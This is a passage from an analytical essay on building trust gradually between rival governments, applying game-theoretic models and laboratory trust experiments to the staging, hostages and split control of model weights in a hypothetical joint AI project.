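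The discussion so far has assumed that the partners stick to their schedule, but they have good reason not to. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, a working paper published in a journal in 2002, Watson (1999) looked for the schedules that serve the partners best if they can commit to them. These schedules generally start small, and reliable and unreliable partners separate quickly. Two reliable partners can reach lasting cooperation no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first.

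If unreliable agents reveal themselves early, both parties can gain by abandoning the rest of the schedule. In the 43-year example, the agent is either reliable or unreliable with a prize of 20. If the level starts at 10 per cent and grows at the limit, an unreliable agent does as well by betraying in the first year as at any later time, so suppose he plans to betray in the first year. If that year passes without a betrayal, the principal is sure that her partner is reliable. The schedule still has 42 years to go before full scale, but there is nobody left to screen out, so both would gain by going to full scale at once.

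An unreliable agent can foresee this. He gets 2 by betraying in the first year. If he cooperates and the principal then jumps to full scale, he gets 0.1 in the first year and a prize of 20 in the second, together worth 18.1. He therefore cooperates, and the principal's confidence after the first year is misplaced. The slow increase in stakes is meant to make early betrayal worthwhile, but it does so only if the agent believes the partners will go through with it.

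Hua and Watson illustrate the problem with two plans that the principal would abandon if she could change them along the way. Both reach full scale in the thirtieth period. In one, all unreliable agents betray in the first period, so the principal then wants to jump from the second period straight to the thirtieth. In the other, they all wait until full scale to betray, so when the thirtieth period arrives, the principal prefers to repeat the twenty-ninth, in which everyone cooperates.

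Which of the two she would rather commit to depends on how much a betrayal hurts her. If it hurts her more than it benefits any agent, she prefers all the betrayals to happen at the beginning. If it hurts her less than it benefits even the least tempted of the unreliable agents, she prefers to let them stay and enjoy their cooperation in the meantime. Rivals who fear for their security are probably closer to the first case, where the problem is the temptation to skip ahead.

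To find a plan that lasts, Hua and Watson let the principal delay the schedule by a period, or skip to any later point in it, whenever the change would fit the agent's incentives. They keep only the plans that she never wants to change in this way. As the periods get shorter, these plans all converge on a single path. The unreliable agents leave one after another, the most tempted first, and the stakes rise at exactly the pace limit of the agent who is about to betray. Enough doubt always remains to keep the principal from skipping ahead.

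Hua and Watson find that a principal who cannot resist speeding up can still begin at a low level. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist who sells something durable cannot resist cutting the price for customers who have not yet bought. The customers foresee the cut and wait, so the monopolist ends up charging a low price from the start. By analogy, the principal might have to begin at a high level and accept the betrayals. Hua and Watson give two reasons why she does not. A betrayal harms her, whereas a sale at a low price still brings the monopolist a profit. She also gets some benefit from a low level while she waits, whereas the monopolist gets nothing from a customer who has not bought.

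Requiring both sides to consent to any acceleration offers no protection, because every agent, honest or not, welcomes any jump that the principal wants. The requirement can help against stalling, since some delays suit only the principal. If the agent can dictate the changes, the level starts higher and rises at a rate that leaves the principal with no expected gain until the last unreliable agent has gone. A government that lets its partner set the pace can expect something similar.

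Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, designed a device that entirely removes the threat of renegotiation in a standard model of a principal and an agent. Messages between the two stay private during renegotiation and become verifiable when they execute the contract. Rival states have no court to execute a contract, so they would need something cruder. They could tie increases in the stakes to things that take years to build, such as power stations and secure sites, or require a new treaty vote for each increase. Either would slow a sudden jump but not make it impossible.

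### Where to start and how long to take

Hua and Watson solve their path exactly for a simple case. The agent is reliable with probability q. Otherwise his prize is equally likely to be any value between a and b, where a is greater than 1/r, the value of lasting cooperation at full scale. A betrayal at full scale costs the principal 1. Let p be the probability that the agent is reliable, given that he has not betrayed yet. If x is now the largest prize that a remaining agent could have, then

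p = q / [q + (1 − q)(x − a)/(b − a)],

and their solution for the level comes down to

α = p^(1 + r).

The principal should begin at q^(1 + r), slightly below the probability that her partner is reliable, and raise the level as her confidence grows. She reaches full scale when the last unreliable agent has gone, at time

T = [(1 − q)(1 + r) / (1 − q + r(bq − a))] × [(1/r) ln((rb − 1)/(ra − 1)) + ((a − bq)/(1 − q)) ln q].

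A loss of 1 equals one year's benefits, which is small for a betrayal between rival states. For a loss of c, integrating Hua and Watson's general equations gives α = p^(1 + rc), and the time to full scale grows in proportion to 1 + rc. The table uses a discount rate of r = 0.1, equivalent to a yearly discount factor of about 0.905, and prizes between 15 and 30.

| Probability that the agent is reliable | Starting level, loss of 1 | Years to full scale | Starting level, loss of 10 | Years to full scale |
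|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.64 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 15 | 0.25 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 37 | 0.04 | 68 |

Pessimism lowers the initial stakes and makes them take longer to rise. Hua and Watson compare this with venture capital, where investors release money in stages. They expect smaller first investments and a longer wait before a public offering in industries that outsiders find hard to judge, and they cite studies by Gompers (1995) and Tian (2011) that are consistent with this.

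Less intuitively, a more dangerous partner can shorten the climb. If the largest possible prize rises from 30 to 60, while the probability of a reliable partner stays at 0.5 and the loss at 1, the starting level doesn't change and the climb shortens from 15 years to 12. Strongly tempted agents give themselves away sooner, so the level can grow faster. Hua and Watson describe the effect the other way round in their commentary, but their formula and proof both imply a shorter climb. If instead the smallest prize of an unreliable agent falls from 15 to 11, close to the dividing line of 10, the climb lengthens to 22 years.

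Along this path the level grows fastest, in percentage terms, at the beginning. With prizes between 15 and 30, it grows by about 6.7 per cent a year while the greediest agents are leaving and by about 3.3 per cent a year towards the end. Starting slowly and speeding up once things have gone well would give the remaining traitors a reason to stay for the faster growth.

The principal's expected payoff from this path is its starting level divided by r. If the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable and she would lose 10 from a betrayal at full scale, the gradual path is worth 2.5 to her. Going to full scale at once is worth 0, because she is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10. If the agent is 80 per cent likely to be reliable and she would lose only 1, the gradual path is worth 7.82 and going to full scale at once is worth 7.80. Starting small is never worse in this model, but the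 benefit is negligible for partners who already trust each other and have little to lose.

Watson finds that cooperation is viable however pessimistic the partners are, but the same formula shows that it can take a very long time to build. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of being reliable and the principal's loss from a betrayal is 10, she should start at one ten-thousandth of full scale and take about 225 years to reach it. Cooperation is viable in the sense that she expects to gain something from it, but no government would think that gain worth the wait.

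### When gains and losses do not follow the level

All these results depend on the benefit, the prize and the loss rising in proportion to the level. This is roughly true of money and trade, but often not of research and military secrets.

The prize for betrayal can jump from one stage to the next. Suppose a traitor could gain 10 from a joint laboratory at half scale, and the partners plan to add an asset at the next stage, such as the weights of a new model, that raises the prize to 25. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent who is collecting 0.5 a year will betray now only if he expects the next prize to be at most (10 − 0.5)/0.9, or about 10.6. A traitor who knows the schedule will therefore wait for the weights. The pace limit applies to the size of the prize, not to the number of staff or chips. Partners may stay within it when they double their budget without adding anything worth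 stealing, but could exceed it by adding a single file.

A slow start can also turn a reliable partner into a traitor if it offers him most of the prize for betrayal while cooperation still brings little benefit. An engineer who spends a year in a small pilot laboratory, for example, might learn most of the techniques that the full one would teach him. Suppose that at full scale lasting cooperation is worth 10 to an agent and the prize for betrayal is 9, so he is reliable. If the prize is already 8 at 10 per cent of full scale, he takes it and leaves, because staying for the 43-year climb is worth only about 1.9 to him at the outset. He would have stayed if the partners had begun at full scale.

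The loss from a betrayal may not shrink with the project. If a betrayal would cost the principal 10 at any scale, perhaps because one intruder inside her network could do all the damage, a pilot exposes her to the same loss as the full project but gives her less in return. She would do better to start at full scale if her partner is likely enough to be reliable, or otherwise to stay out of the project until she has fixed that vulnerability.

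Small projects may also yield no benefit. Angelucci and Orzach attach a fixed cost to every project, and a joint laboratory would have such costs too, for guards, translators and inspectors. If they came to 0.2 a year, any level below 0.2 would lose money for both sides, and the plans in the table that start at 0.17 and 0.04 would be impossible. Hua and Watson point out that their result depends on the principal being able to start small. If she could choose only between nothing and full scale, she could never trust an agent whose chance of being reliable was below some threshold. The smallest workable stage therefore limits how much distrust a phased build-up can overcome, so two governments should find out how large that stage is before they argue about the pace.

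## Dividing the stakes between stages: what experiments found

The players in Hua and Watson's game calculate perfectly and care only about their own payoffs. Real people often don't, so economists have tested starting small in laboratory experiments, usually by paying students according to how well they play. Most results support starting small, but the gains are often modest, and in some conditions partners do better without it.

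### How much to hold back for the second stage

Andreoni and Samuelson ran the token game from the first section with 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin, in five sessions of 22. In each of 20 rounds, a computer paired every student with a new, anonymous partner, and the two played the game twice in a row. Each player's stakes in the two stages added up to 10 points, which the computer split at random in one-point steps, from all 10 in the first stage to all 10 in the second. A pair earned 20 points if neither player ever cooperated and 60 if both always did. The students took home between $7 and $24.

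| Share of the stake in stage two | Players cooperating in stage one | Players cooperating in stage two | Average joint earnings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Pairs earned most when the second stage held 60 per cent of the stake, and a curve fitted to all 1,100 games peaks at 65 per cent. The best second stage is therefore about one and a half to two times as large as the first. Pairs earned least, 24.2 points, when the whole stake was in the second stage. The best split earned 35 per cent more than that but only about 5 per cent more than an equal split, so avoiding the extremes matters much more than finding the exact ratio.

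The cooperation rates explain the peak. Each player who cooperates adds twice the stake to the pair's total, so a stage adds four times its stake, multiplied by the share of players who cooperate. With 60 per cent held back, the first stage added 4 × 4 × 0.55, or 8.8 points, and the second added 4 × 6 × 0.16, or 3.8. The smaller stage produced about 70 per cent of the gains. The prospect of a large second stage gave players a reason to cooperate in the first, but few cooperated in the second. With 90 per cent held back, 78 per cent of players cooperated in the first stage, but its stake was too small to add much, and only 8 per cent cooperated in the second.

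Betrayal becomes more common again when the second stage is too large, as Andreoni and Samuelson's model predicts. More of the players who cooperate in the first stage are then planning to betray in the second, so their partners learn less from that cooperation, and the gain from betraying is larger. In the 232 games where both stages counted and both players cooperated in the first, both cooperated again in only 26, both defected in 127, and one defected in 79.

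These low rates partly reflect the last-step problem, since everybody knew that the second stage was the end.

Cooperation fell as players gained experience, but the estimated best split hardly changed. In the last ten rounds, 35 per cent of players cooperated in the first stage and 11 per cent in the second, compared with 44 and 20 per cent over the whole experiment, while the estimated best split was 68 per cent. Andreoni and Samuelson also found that players cooperated more readily whenever less was at stake, even at the end of the game, which their model had not predicted. When the second stage held only a tenth of the points, 38 per cent cooperated in it.

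### When the partners choose the split themselves

In the Wisconsin experiment, the computer imposed the split, but Andreoni and colleagues later let the players decide. Before each game, both players proposed a split, the computer picked one at random, and the players saw the result without learning whose it was. Two sessions of 22 students lasted 20 rounds, and a third lasted 40.

The best split was almost the same as before, at 66 per cent for the second stage, but the players did not start there. In the first six rounds of the shorter sessions, 61 per cent of players put more of the stake in the first stage on average, and 36 per cent put more in the second. By the last six rounds, 54 per cent put more in the second stage and 36 per cent put more in the first. The average share kept for the second stage rose from about 46 to 56 per cent over 20 rounds, and in the longer session it reached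 about 62 per cent after 40. People can evidently learn to start small without instruction, but slowly, over dozens of attempts with different partners, whereas two governments setting up a joint project would get only one attempt.

In the last ten rounds, pairs that set the stakes themselves also earned about 10 per cent more than pairs playing with imposed splits. Part of that gap arose because the computer often drew bad splits. Comparing only games with 40 to 60 per cent of the stakes in the second stage removes most of this effect, and the gap in those games was larger, at about 19 per cent, or 4.4 points. But over all 20 rounds, neither difference was statistically significant, and at more lopsided splits the players' own choices brought no gain.

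Andreoni and colleagues think that players learn about their partners from the proposals. A player who proposed 60 per cent and then saw 50 per cent put into effect could infer that her partner had also wanted a balanced game. In the last ten rounds, players in this position were 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first stage than players who could see that their partner's proposal was unlike their own. Over the whole experiment the difference was only 2 points, so if the effect is real, players must have learned to read proposals this way. Another possible explanation is that people who propose balanced splits are more cooperative.

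If proposals do carry information, rival governments would do better to negotiate a schedule than to accept one from a mediator, because each could learn from what the other asked for. But a government planning a betrayal could easily exploit this by proposing the same balanced schedule as an honest one, and the theory allows for an outcome in which every kind of player makes the same proposal.

### Gradual steps and sudden jumps

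Two stages are too few to show whether the steps in between matter. An experiment at Renmin University of China in Beijing, in July 2010, used twelve. The 256 participants, most of them students, played in groups of four. At each stage, every member had 20 points and could either contribute a fixed stake to a common project or contribute nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone contributed nothing, those who had contributed lost their stake. Afterwards, the members learned only whether the project had succeeded. They didn't know how many stages there would be or what the later stakes were.

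Economists call this a weakest-link game. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a member who is sure that the other three will pay does best by paying too, so the only danger is that someone will doubt the others and not pay. Paying is worthwhile if the chance that all three others will pay is at least one half. If they decide independently, each must be about 79 per cent likely to pay.

Three sets of 18 groups took different paths to the same high stake, which was 14 points in most sessions. The first set played for it from the beginning. The second played for 2 points in each of the first six periods, then jumped to the high stake. The third began at 2 points and went up by 2 each period, reaching the high stake in the seventh.

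| Path to the high stake | Groups succeeding in period 7 | Groups succeeding in period 12 |
|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Six periods at 2 points, then a jump | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Small rise every period | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

The gradual groups' advantage over the groups that started high is unlikely to be due to chance. Their advantage over the groups that jumped narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06) because there were only 18 groups per path. To check whether the gradual groups succeeded only because they felt rich enough to take risks, the experimenters also ran ten groups that started high but received a larger attendance fee. Only three of those ten succeeded in the seventh period.

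Most groups that started at the high stake failed in the first period and kept failing. In that period, about 60 per cent of players paid the high stake and more than 90 per cent paid the low one. A project needs all four members to pay, so at these rates about one group in eight would succeed at the high stake and two in three at the low one, which is close to what happened. Groups that failed in one period seldom succeeded in the next, while groups that succeeded nearly always did so again if the stake stayed the same.

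For six periods, the groups that jumped had done as well as the gradual ones, with about 70 per cent succeeding. At the jump, the share of players who paid fell by only about 15 percentage points, but the share of groups that succeeded fell by about 40, because a group failed if even one member did not pay. Succeeding six times at 2 points had given members little reason to expect the others to risk 14.

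After twelve periods, the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups, which all played for the high stake. In the first period after the shuffle, 86 per cent of the players whose stakes had risen gradually paid in, against 74 per cent of the rest. Their new partners often didn't do the same, and by the second period the gap had disappeared. The players from the gradual groups ended up earning no more than the others. The trust that people build gradually therefore seems to be mostly confidence in particular partners, and only a little of it extends to strangers. A change of government could have a similar effect on cooperation between states.

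The gradual groups' stake doubled at the first step and rose by half at the second, much faster than the pace limit usually allows. This doesn't contradict Hua and Watson, because their limit exists to stop a traitor from waiting for a bigger prize, and the weakest-link game has no such prize. The Beijing result is most relevant to partners who want the project to succeed but doubt that the other will dare to commit. It doesn't show that raising the stakes gradually would work against a partner who intends to steal when they are highest.

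Other experiments with stepwise growth are mostly favourable. Andreoni and colleagues cite Weber (2006), who found that groups coordinate better if they begin with few members and grow slowly, and two experiments from 2016 by Kamijo, Ozono and Shimizu in which increasing stakes could help groups work together. But Offerman and van der Veen (2013), who studied subsidies intended to revive cooperation after it had failed, found that raising the subsidy quickly worked better than raising it gradually when the final subsidy was substantial.

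### When starting small costs more than it saves

Most of these experiments test which way of raising the stakes is best. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) tested whether partners do better when they can take small steps at all. They recruited 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz for a game in which a sender decides how far to trust a receiver, who then cooperates or betrays. In half the sessions the sender could choose no, low, medium or high trust, while in the other half she could choose only none or high.

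After every round, the pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing another, so neither player knew which round was the last. The experimenters also made each round worth less to receivers than the one before, so that a receiver who cared only about money would eventually betray. One receiver in eight was a computer that never betrayed.

The sender got 24 points in a round without trust. With high trust, she got 56 if the receiver cooperated and nothing if he betrayed her. A pair played four rounds on average, so refusing to trust was worth 96 points to her, and high trust was worth 224 with a reliable receiver. With a receiver who betrayed her immediately, high trust was worth 72, because she got nothing in the first round and then 24 in each of three more rounds on average. High trust was therefore the better choice if the receiver was at least 16 per cent likely to be reliable.

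Kartal and colleagues varied this threshold and the share of unreliable receivers across four versions of the game. They measured joint earnings on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full cooperation throughout).

| Version | Chance of a reliable partner at which high trust pays | Joint earnings with small steps | Joint earnings, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger loss from betrayal | 26% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
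| Smaller gain from cooperation | 33% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gain, and three receivers in eight certain to betray | 33% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Small steps helped only in the last version. Without them, about 60 per cent of senders in that version offered no trust in either of the first two rounds. Small steps did significant harm in the baseline, and in the two middle versions the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

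They did harm because people used them when they didn't need to. In the baseline, 67 per cent of senders began with low trust, although enough receivers were honest for high trust to be profitable. If the receiver cooperated while the sender was testing, the pair together earned 54 points a round instead of the 98 they would have earned at high trust. Receivers bore most of this loss. Hua and Watson's finding that starting small never leaves the cautious party worse off concerns only her payoff, so a reliable partner may still lose from a long test.

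Receivers were also less trustworthy when small steps were available, even when a sender skipped them and offered high trust immediately. Kartal and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Frequent testing may signal that betrayal is normal and nobody expects honour, which discourages people who would otherwise have behaved well. Alternatively, the additional choices may have made players think harder about their own advantage. Small steps therefore protected senders less than the theory predicts, and senders' earnings rose significantly only in the fourth version.

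A small first stake also made receivers look more trustworthy than they were. In the first round of the baseline game with small steps, 59 per cent of the human receivers cooperated at low trust, 29 per cent at medium and 24 per cent at high. Senders met receivers at random, so these groups should be alike. If so, about six in ten of those who cooperated at low trust would not have done so at high trust. In the theory, a receiver who wants only money may cooperate at low trust to look reliable, but betrays as soon as the sender moves up to medium. Much of the screening therefore happens at the middle step, and partners who went directly from a token first stage to a large one would lose that protection.

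Rival governments are probably closest to the fourth version, since each doubts the other and many officials on both sides expect betrayal. But this depends on the partners and can change. Two governments that had already carried out a successful arms agreement might be nearer the baseline, and a long series of tiny steps would then waste time and perhaps goodwill.

Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues (2008) also found mixed results in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*. They let one player invest in another in small, increasing amounts, and compared this with a single investment, investments that could only shrink, and investments of any size. Playing repeatedly produced more cooperation than playing once. Players who had the choice seemed to prefer building up gradually, but that preference is weak evidence that the method works. Brown and colleagues (2004), whom Kartal and colleagues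 cite, studied employers and workers in relationships with a known end. The successful pairs began with high wages and high effort rather than building up to them.

### What buyers do with new suppliers

Companies that start small have far more money at stake than laboratory experiments can offer. Mary Lou Egan and Ashoka Mody (1992) surveyed American buyers, including manufacturers, retailers and importers, who dealt with factories in developing countries. The buyers often began with a small order, perhaps for a simple product, and expanded the relationship over time.

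Most buyers were trying to find out whether a factory's managers could meet their requirements for price, quality and delivery. Old machinery worried them less, because a well-run factory can install new machines. Buyers learn more from an order the closer it is to what their company eventually wants, and more still if they send engineers to the plant. These buyers were therefore mainly learning about competence, though some also cared whether suppliers kept their promises. Suppliers trying to enter a new market sometimes promised quantities or dates they could not meet.

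The survey is good evidence that experienced companies choose to start small, but it can't show that they were right to, because it did not compare them with similar companies that began with large orders. Microcredit lenders also commonly start poor borrowers with very small loans and increase them after each repayment, but Kartal and colleagues knew of no field study showing that the steep increases in common use are best.

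A buyer disappointed by a small first order can try another factory. Two rival governments that want to stop racing each other have no substitute partner, so they lose more if the first stage fails.

### How far the results apply to governments

The sums in these experiments were small. A player in Beijing earned about $3 in total, and the most anyone won in the first Wisconsin experiment was $24. Since people in Wisconsin cooperated less as the stakes increased, these experiments may overstate how often governments would cooperate on projects that put their security at risk. On the other hand, the players were anonymous strangers who in most cases met only once, and those in Beijing could not talk to each other. Officials who negotiate for years can talk to each other and have reputations to protect.

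Another difference is that every player quickly learned what had happened. Even in Beijing, where members could not see who had held out, they knew as soon as a project failed that somebody had. A government might run a secret parallel project for years without its partner finding out, and a stage that appeared to go well would then be weak evidence of good faith.

Success in one stage also did not make a player stronger in the next. In Wisconsin, the winner of the first round earned points, but the other player faced exactly the same choices in the second. In a joint AI laboratory, what a partner learns in the first stage may make betrayal more profitable in the second or help it win a conflict outside the project. The players in the experiments also had no way to attack each other, and raising the stakes gradually took them minutes. Rivals would need years, during which either might decide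 to attack.

These differences are large enough that a designer should not copy the numbers. The 60 per cent share comes from one game with two stages and a known end, and the experiments give no reason to expect the same figure in a project with six stages and no fixed end. Two simpler findings are more likely to hold for governments, because they depend on how people, including officials, judge each other. Sudden jumps in the stakes undermine the confidence that small steps have built, and holding nearly everything back for the last stage invites betrayal in that stage.

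An experiment closer to the problem would have teams make the decisions, hide some betrayals for several rounds, and let the gains from one stage change the players' strength in the next. It would also let a player pay to end the game by force, so researchers could measure how often a slow build-up provokes an attack.

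## Choosing which assets to commit first

Players in the laboratory experiments staked interchangeable points, but the partners in a joint AI project would contribute things as different as cash, engineers and software. Two governments might each put in assets worth a billion dollars at the first stage and run very different risks because only one can take its contribution back. The order in which they commit their assets therefore matters as much as the amount.

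### What each asset exposes

The table compares seven assets that governments might bring to a joint project. The last column is a rough judgement, since nobody has built such a project.

| Asset | Can its owner withdraw it? | Can the partner copy it? | What its owner loses if cooperation ends | What it adds to the project's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments, but not money already spent | No | Its share of anything the partner controls | A great deal once it buys chips and talent |
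| Staff | Yes, but not what they have taught | Partly, by learning from them | Any researchers who choose to stay | A great deal if the best people come |
| Chips on the partner's territory | Only with the partner's consent | No | The chips and all their future work | A great deal |
| Test results | No | Yes | Little, unless they reveal weaknesses | Little directly |
| Training data | No | Yes | Exclusive use of the data | Moderate, or more if the data are rare |
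| Algorithms | No | Yes, even from memory | Its research lead | A great deal, since the same chips achieve more |
| Model weights | No | Yes, completely | Its lead in that model and control over its use | A finished system at once |

Money is a natural first contribution, because a government can stop paying at any time. Test results are also easy to share, sometimes without revealing anything else. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the American company Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, supplied confidential questions about biology. The organisation OpenMined ran the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents its operator should not be able to read. Each side could refuse any computation, and neither saw the other's secrets. The evaluation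 took less than two hours once both parts were in place. OpenMined would have to scale up the method for the largest models, and rivals would also have to agree on who owned the computer.

Model weights are the most dangerous asset to share. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a thief who copies the weights gets the model without doing the research. They add that a thief can remove a model's safeguards with relatively little extra training.

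Weights are useless to anyone without the chips to run them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses countries that depend on foreign AI, accordingly recommends keeping both the weights and the capacity to run them. Committing two assets can therefore carry more risk than the sum of their separate risks. A partner that already has the other side's chips on its soil gains more from copying the weights, so a designer should assess the two together even if they are committed at different stages.

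### Why a copied file is a poor hostage

A hostage deters betrayal because its owner forfeits it by breaking the agreement. If the United States gives China an algorithm, the United States still has the original, so it forfeits nothing more if it later betrays China. China can now leave with the algorithm, and it has put nothing of its own at risk. Exchanging algorithms does not solve this, because it increases what each side gains by leaving without increasing what that side forfeits.

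By contrast, China would lose any chips it owned in an American data centre if it left the agreement. Chips are also easier to track than files. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose monitoring AI development through its chips because they are expensive and specialised, and leading projects need thousands of them.

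A stake deters its owner only as much as the owner would mind losing it. In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist Friedman describes how King Stephen of England took John Marshall's son William as security for John's promise to surrender. John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. Staking chips would do little to deter a government that could easily replace them, or one that doubted its partner's willingness to seize them.

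A stake can also tempt the side that holds it to walk out. Suppose each government has chips worth 40 on the other's territory. A government that walks out loses its own 40 but seizes its partner's 40. If it can use the seized chips, the exchange does not deter it from leaving. The best stake is therefore an asset that its owner values but that has no value to the holder.

One approach is to let owners disable their chips remotely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an allied project with half its data centres in the United States and the rest spread across the other founding members. The leaders of every founding member would have kill switches as a safeguard in case the United States took over the data centres once the project had produced AGI. Rivals would need great confidence that the switches worked, since the host would physically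 hold the hardware and have years to study it.

Scarcity can have a similar effect. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate that American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones. Losing chips placed in America would therefore hurt China more than seizing them would help America. If America placed chips in China, their seizure would be a small loss for America and a large gain for China.

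### When a partner will stay

Whether a partner stays depends on four quantities:

- K is what it can carry off, meaning the extra value it would get from the project's assets by using them outside the agreement.
- H is the value of any head start this gives it over its former partner.
- S is the stake it forfeits by leaving.
- V is the value today of all its future benefits from cooperating, less what it could achieve alone.

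The partner stays if

K + H < S + V.

This is the trust game's test for a reliable partner, but it splits the gain from betrayal into K and H and adds a forfeitable stake to the value of the relationship. The designer has to apply it to both partners at every stage.

The following numbers are invented. Country A leads in AI and country B is behind. Each country can remotely disable the chips it owns, so neither gains by seizing the other's. V counts only the benefits of continuing at the current stage, so the early stages do not depend on a promise of later ones.

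| Stage | What the partners add | K | H | S | V | Comparison for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Money, test results, a few staff | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 < 10, so B stays |
| 2 | Chips on each other's territory, training data, some algorithms | 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 < 30, so B stays |
| 3 | A full copy of the weights for each partner | 40 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 60 > 45, so B leaves |

B behaves well for two stages and then leaves with the model. It may not have planned this from the start, because in the first two stages it was better off staying whatever it intended.

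The partners can fix the third stage by enlarging the stake. B would have to deposit more than 35. With a stake of 40, staying would be worth 65 to B and leaving would be worth 60. Nobody can measure these figures accurately, so a real designer would want a much larger margin. The fix would fail if B could use A's chips after seizing them, because with 40 of A's chips on its territory, B would gain 100 by leaving.

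Alternatively, the partners can split control of the weights so that neither can use or copy them without the other's agreement. Suppose B can query the model but not copy it. B can still take data and algorithms, and it will learn something from the model's answers, so say K falls to 12 and H to 6. B then compares 18 from leaving with 45 from staying, and stays.

Split control can work even if it is imperfect. If B tries to extract the weights as it leaves and succeeds with probability p, it expects to gain 18 + 42p, which is less than 45 as long as p is below about 64 per cent. But this assumes A notices the attempt. If B could copy the weights secretly, it could keep its stake and keep benefiting from the cooperation, so no stake would deter it. Controls on weights therefore have to detect theft as well as make it difficult.

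### What split control can do in 2026

Two partners can easily split a stored model. They encrypt the weights with a secret number k, the key. They then choose a random number r, give r to one partner and k − r to the other, and destroy k. The subtraction wraps round at a fixed maximum, like hours on a clock, so that the difference also looks random. Neither number reveals anything about the key by itself, but adding them recovers it. Forethought proposes a version for its nine founding members, in which each would hold part of the encrypted weights and two thirds of the members would have to agree to decrypt them.

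With two partners, either can shut the model down by refusing to agree. A third country could hold another part, with any two parts enough to run the model, but that country could then side with one partner against the other.

An ordinary computer has to decrypt a model's weights before it can run them, and whoever controls that computer at that moment may be able to copy them.

In principle, partners can avoid this by using cryptography that computes on data while it stays encrypted or split between several parties. This works for small models but is far too slow for large ones. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 such systems. The largest model run under standard cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. The paper projects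 that a model with 70 billion weights would need minutes to hours to produce each token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Most of the systems also assume that every party follows the procedure and only tries to learn what it can from it, which is probably too optimistic about a rival's intelligence service.

Secure enclaves are much faster. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) judges them the only pragmatic way to protect a large language model while it runs. An enclave keeps the weights encrypted in memory and can issue a cryptographic certificate that lets a distant partner check which program it is running. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers have accepted weaker protection against physical attack to keep enclaves fast, so users must trust whoever houses the machines. Gekker and colleagues warn that enclaves were not built for sustained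 attack by the most capable adversaries. An enclave might stop a curious technician from copying American weights in a Chinese data centre, but it would be unwise to rely on one against the Chinese state.

Gekker and colleagues recommend developing a secure weight module, a stronger device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant case. They report that leading firms estimate 18 months to four years to achieve resistance to state-level tampering alone. They think a complete module is probably several years from production, so a project that wants to share weights in 2027 cannot count on having one.

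For now, the most practical form of split control is for both partners to keep the working copies in very few buildings, guard those buildings together, and use the model remotely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining weights in a similar way for monitoring, and stresses that the other party must be able to verify the security, including against insiders. It also warns that security good enough to withstand the most capable states could take many years to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring, since successful thieves keep quiet and victims may not know.

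*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a phased allied project that trains a pilot model on a jointly acquired computing cluster. Members could then either use the model remotely or transfer it to licensed bodies in their own countries. Transferring the model is faster for users and may suit allies, but for rivals it recreates the third stage of the invented example.

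Even when a partner can only use a model remotely, it can train its own model on the answers it receives, a technique called distillation. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation has given Chinese companies about six and a half months of progress. Anthropic says, based on its own early evidence, that hiding its models' detailed reasoning has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round this. ChinaTalk notes that a coding model's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Partners who share a model for programming should therefore set K well above zero, even if the weights never leave the owner's servers.

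### Why equal steps are not equal risks

Matching contributions can be unequal in value, even though they look fair and negotiators tend to like them. If both governments shared all their algorithms and weights on the same day, the leader would give up far more than the laggard. Most Chinese companies already publish the weights of their best models, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* points out, so China would have much less left to reveal.

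The size of the imbalance depends on how far ahead the leader is. On an index that combines many tests, the research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk adds about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. It also reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that the American advantage in computing power would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation has cut this lead in half.

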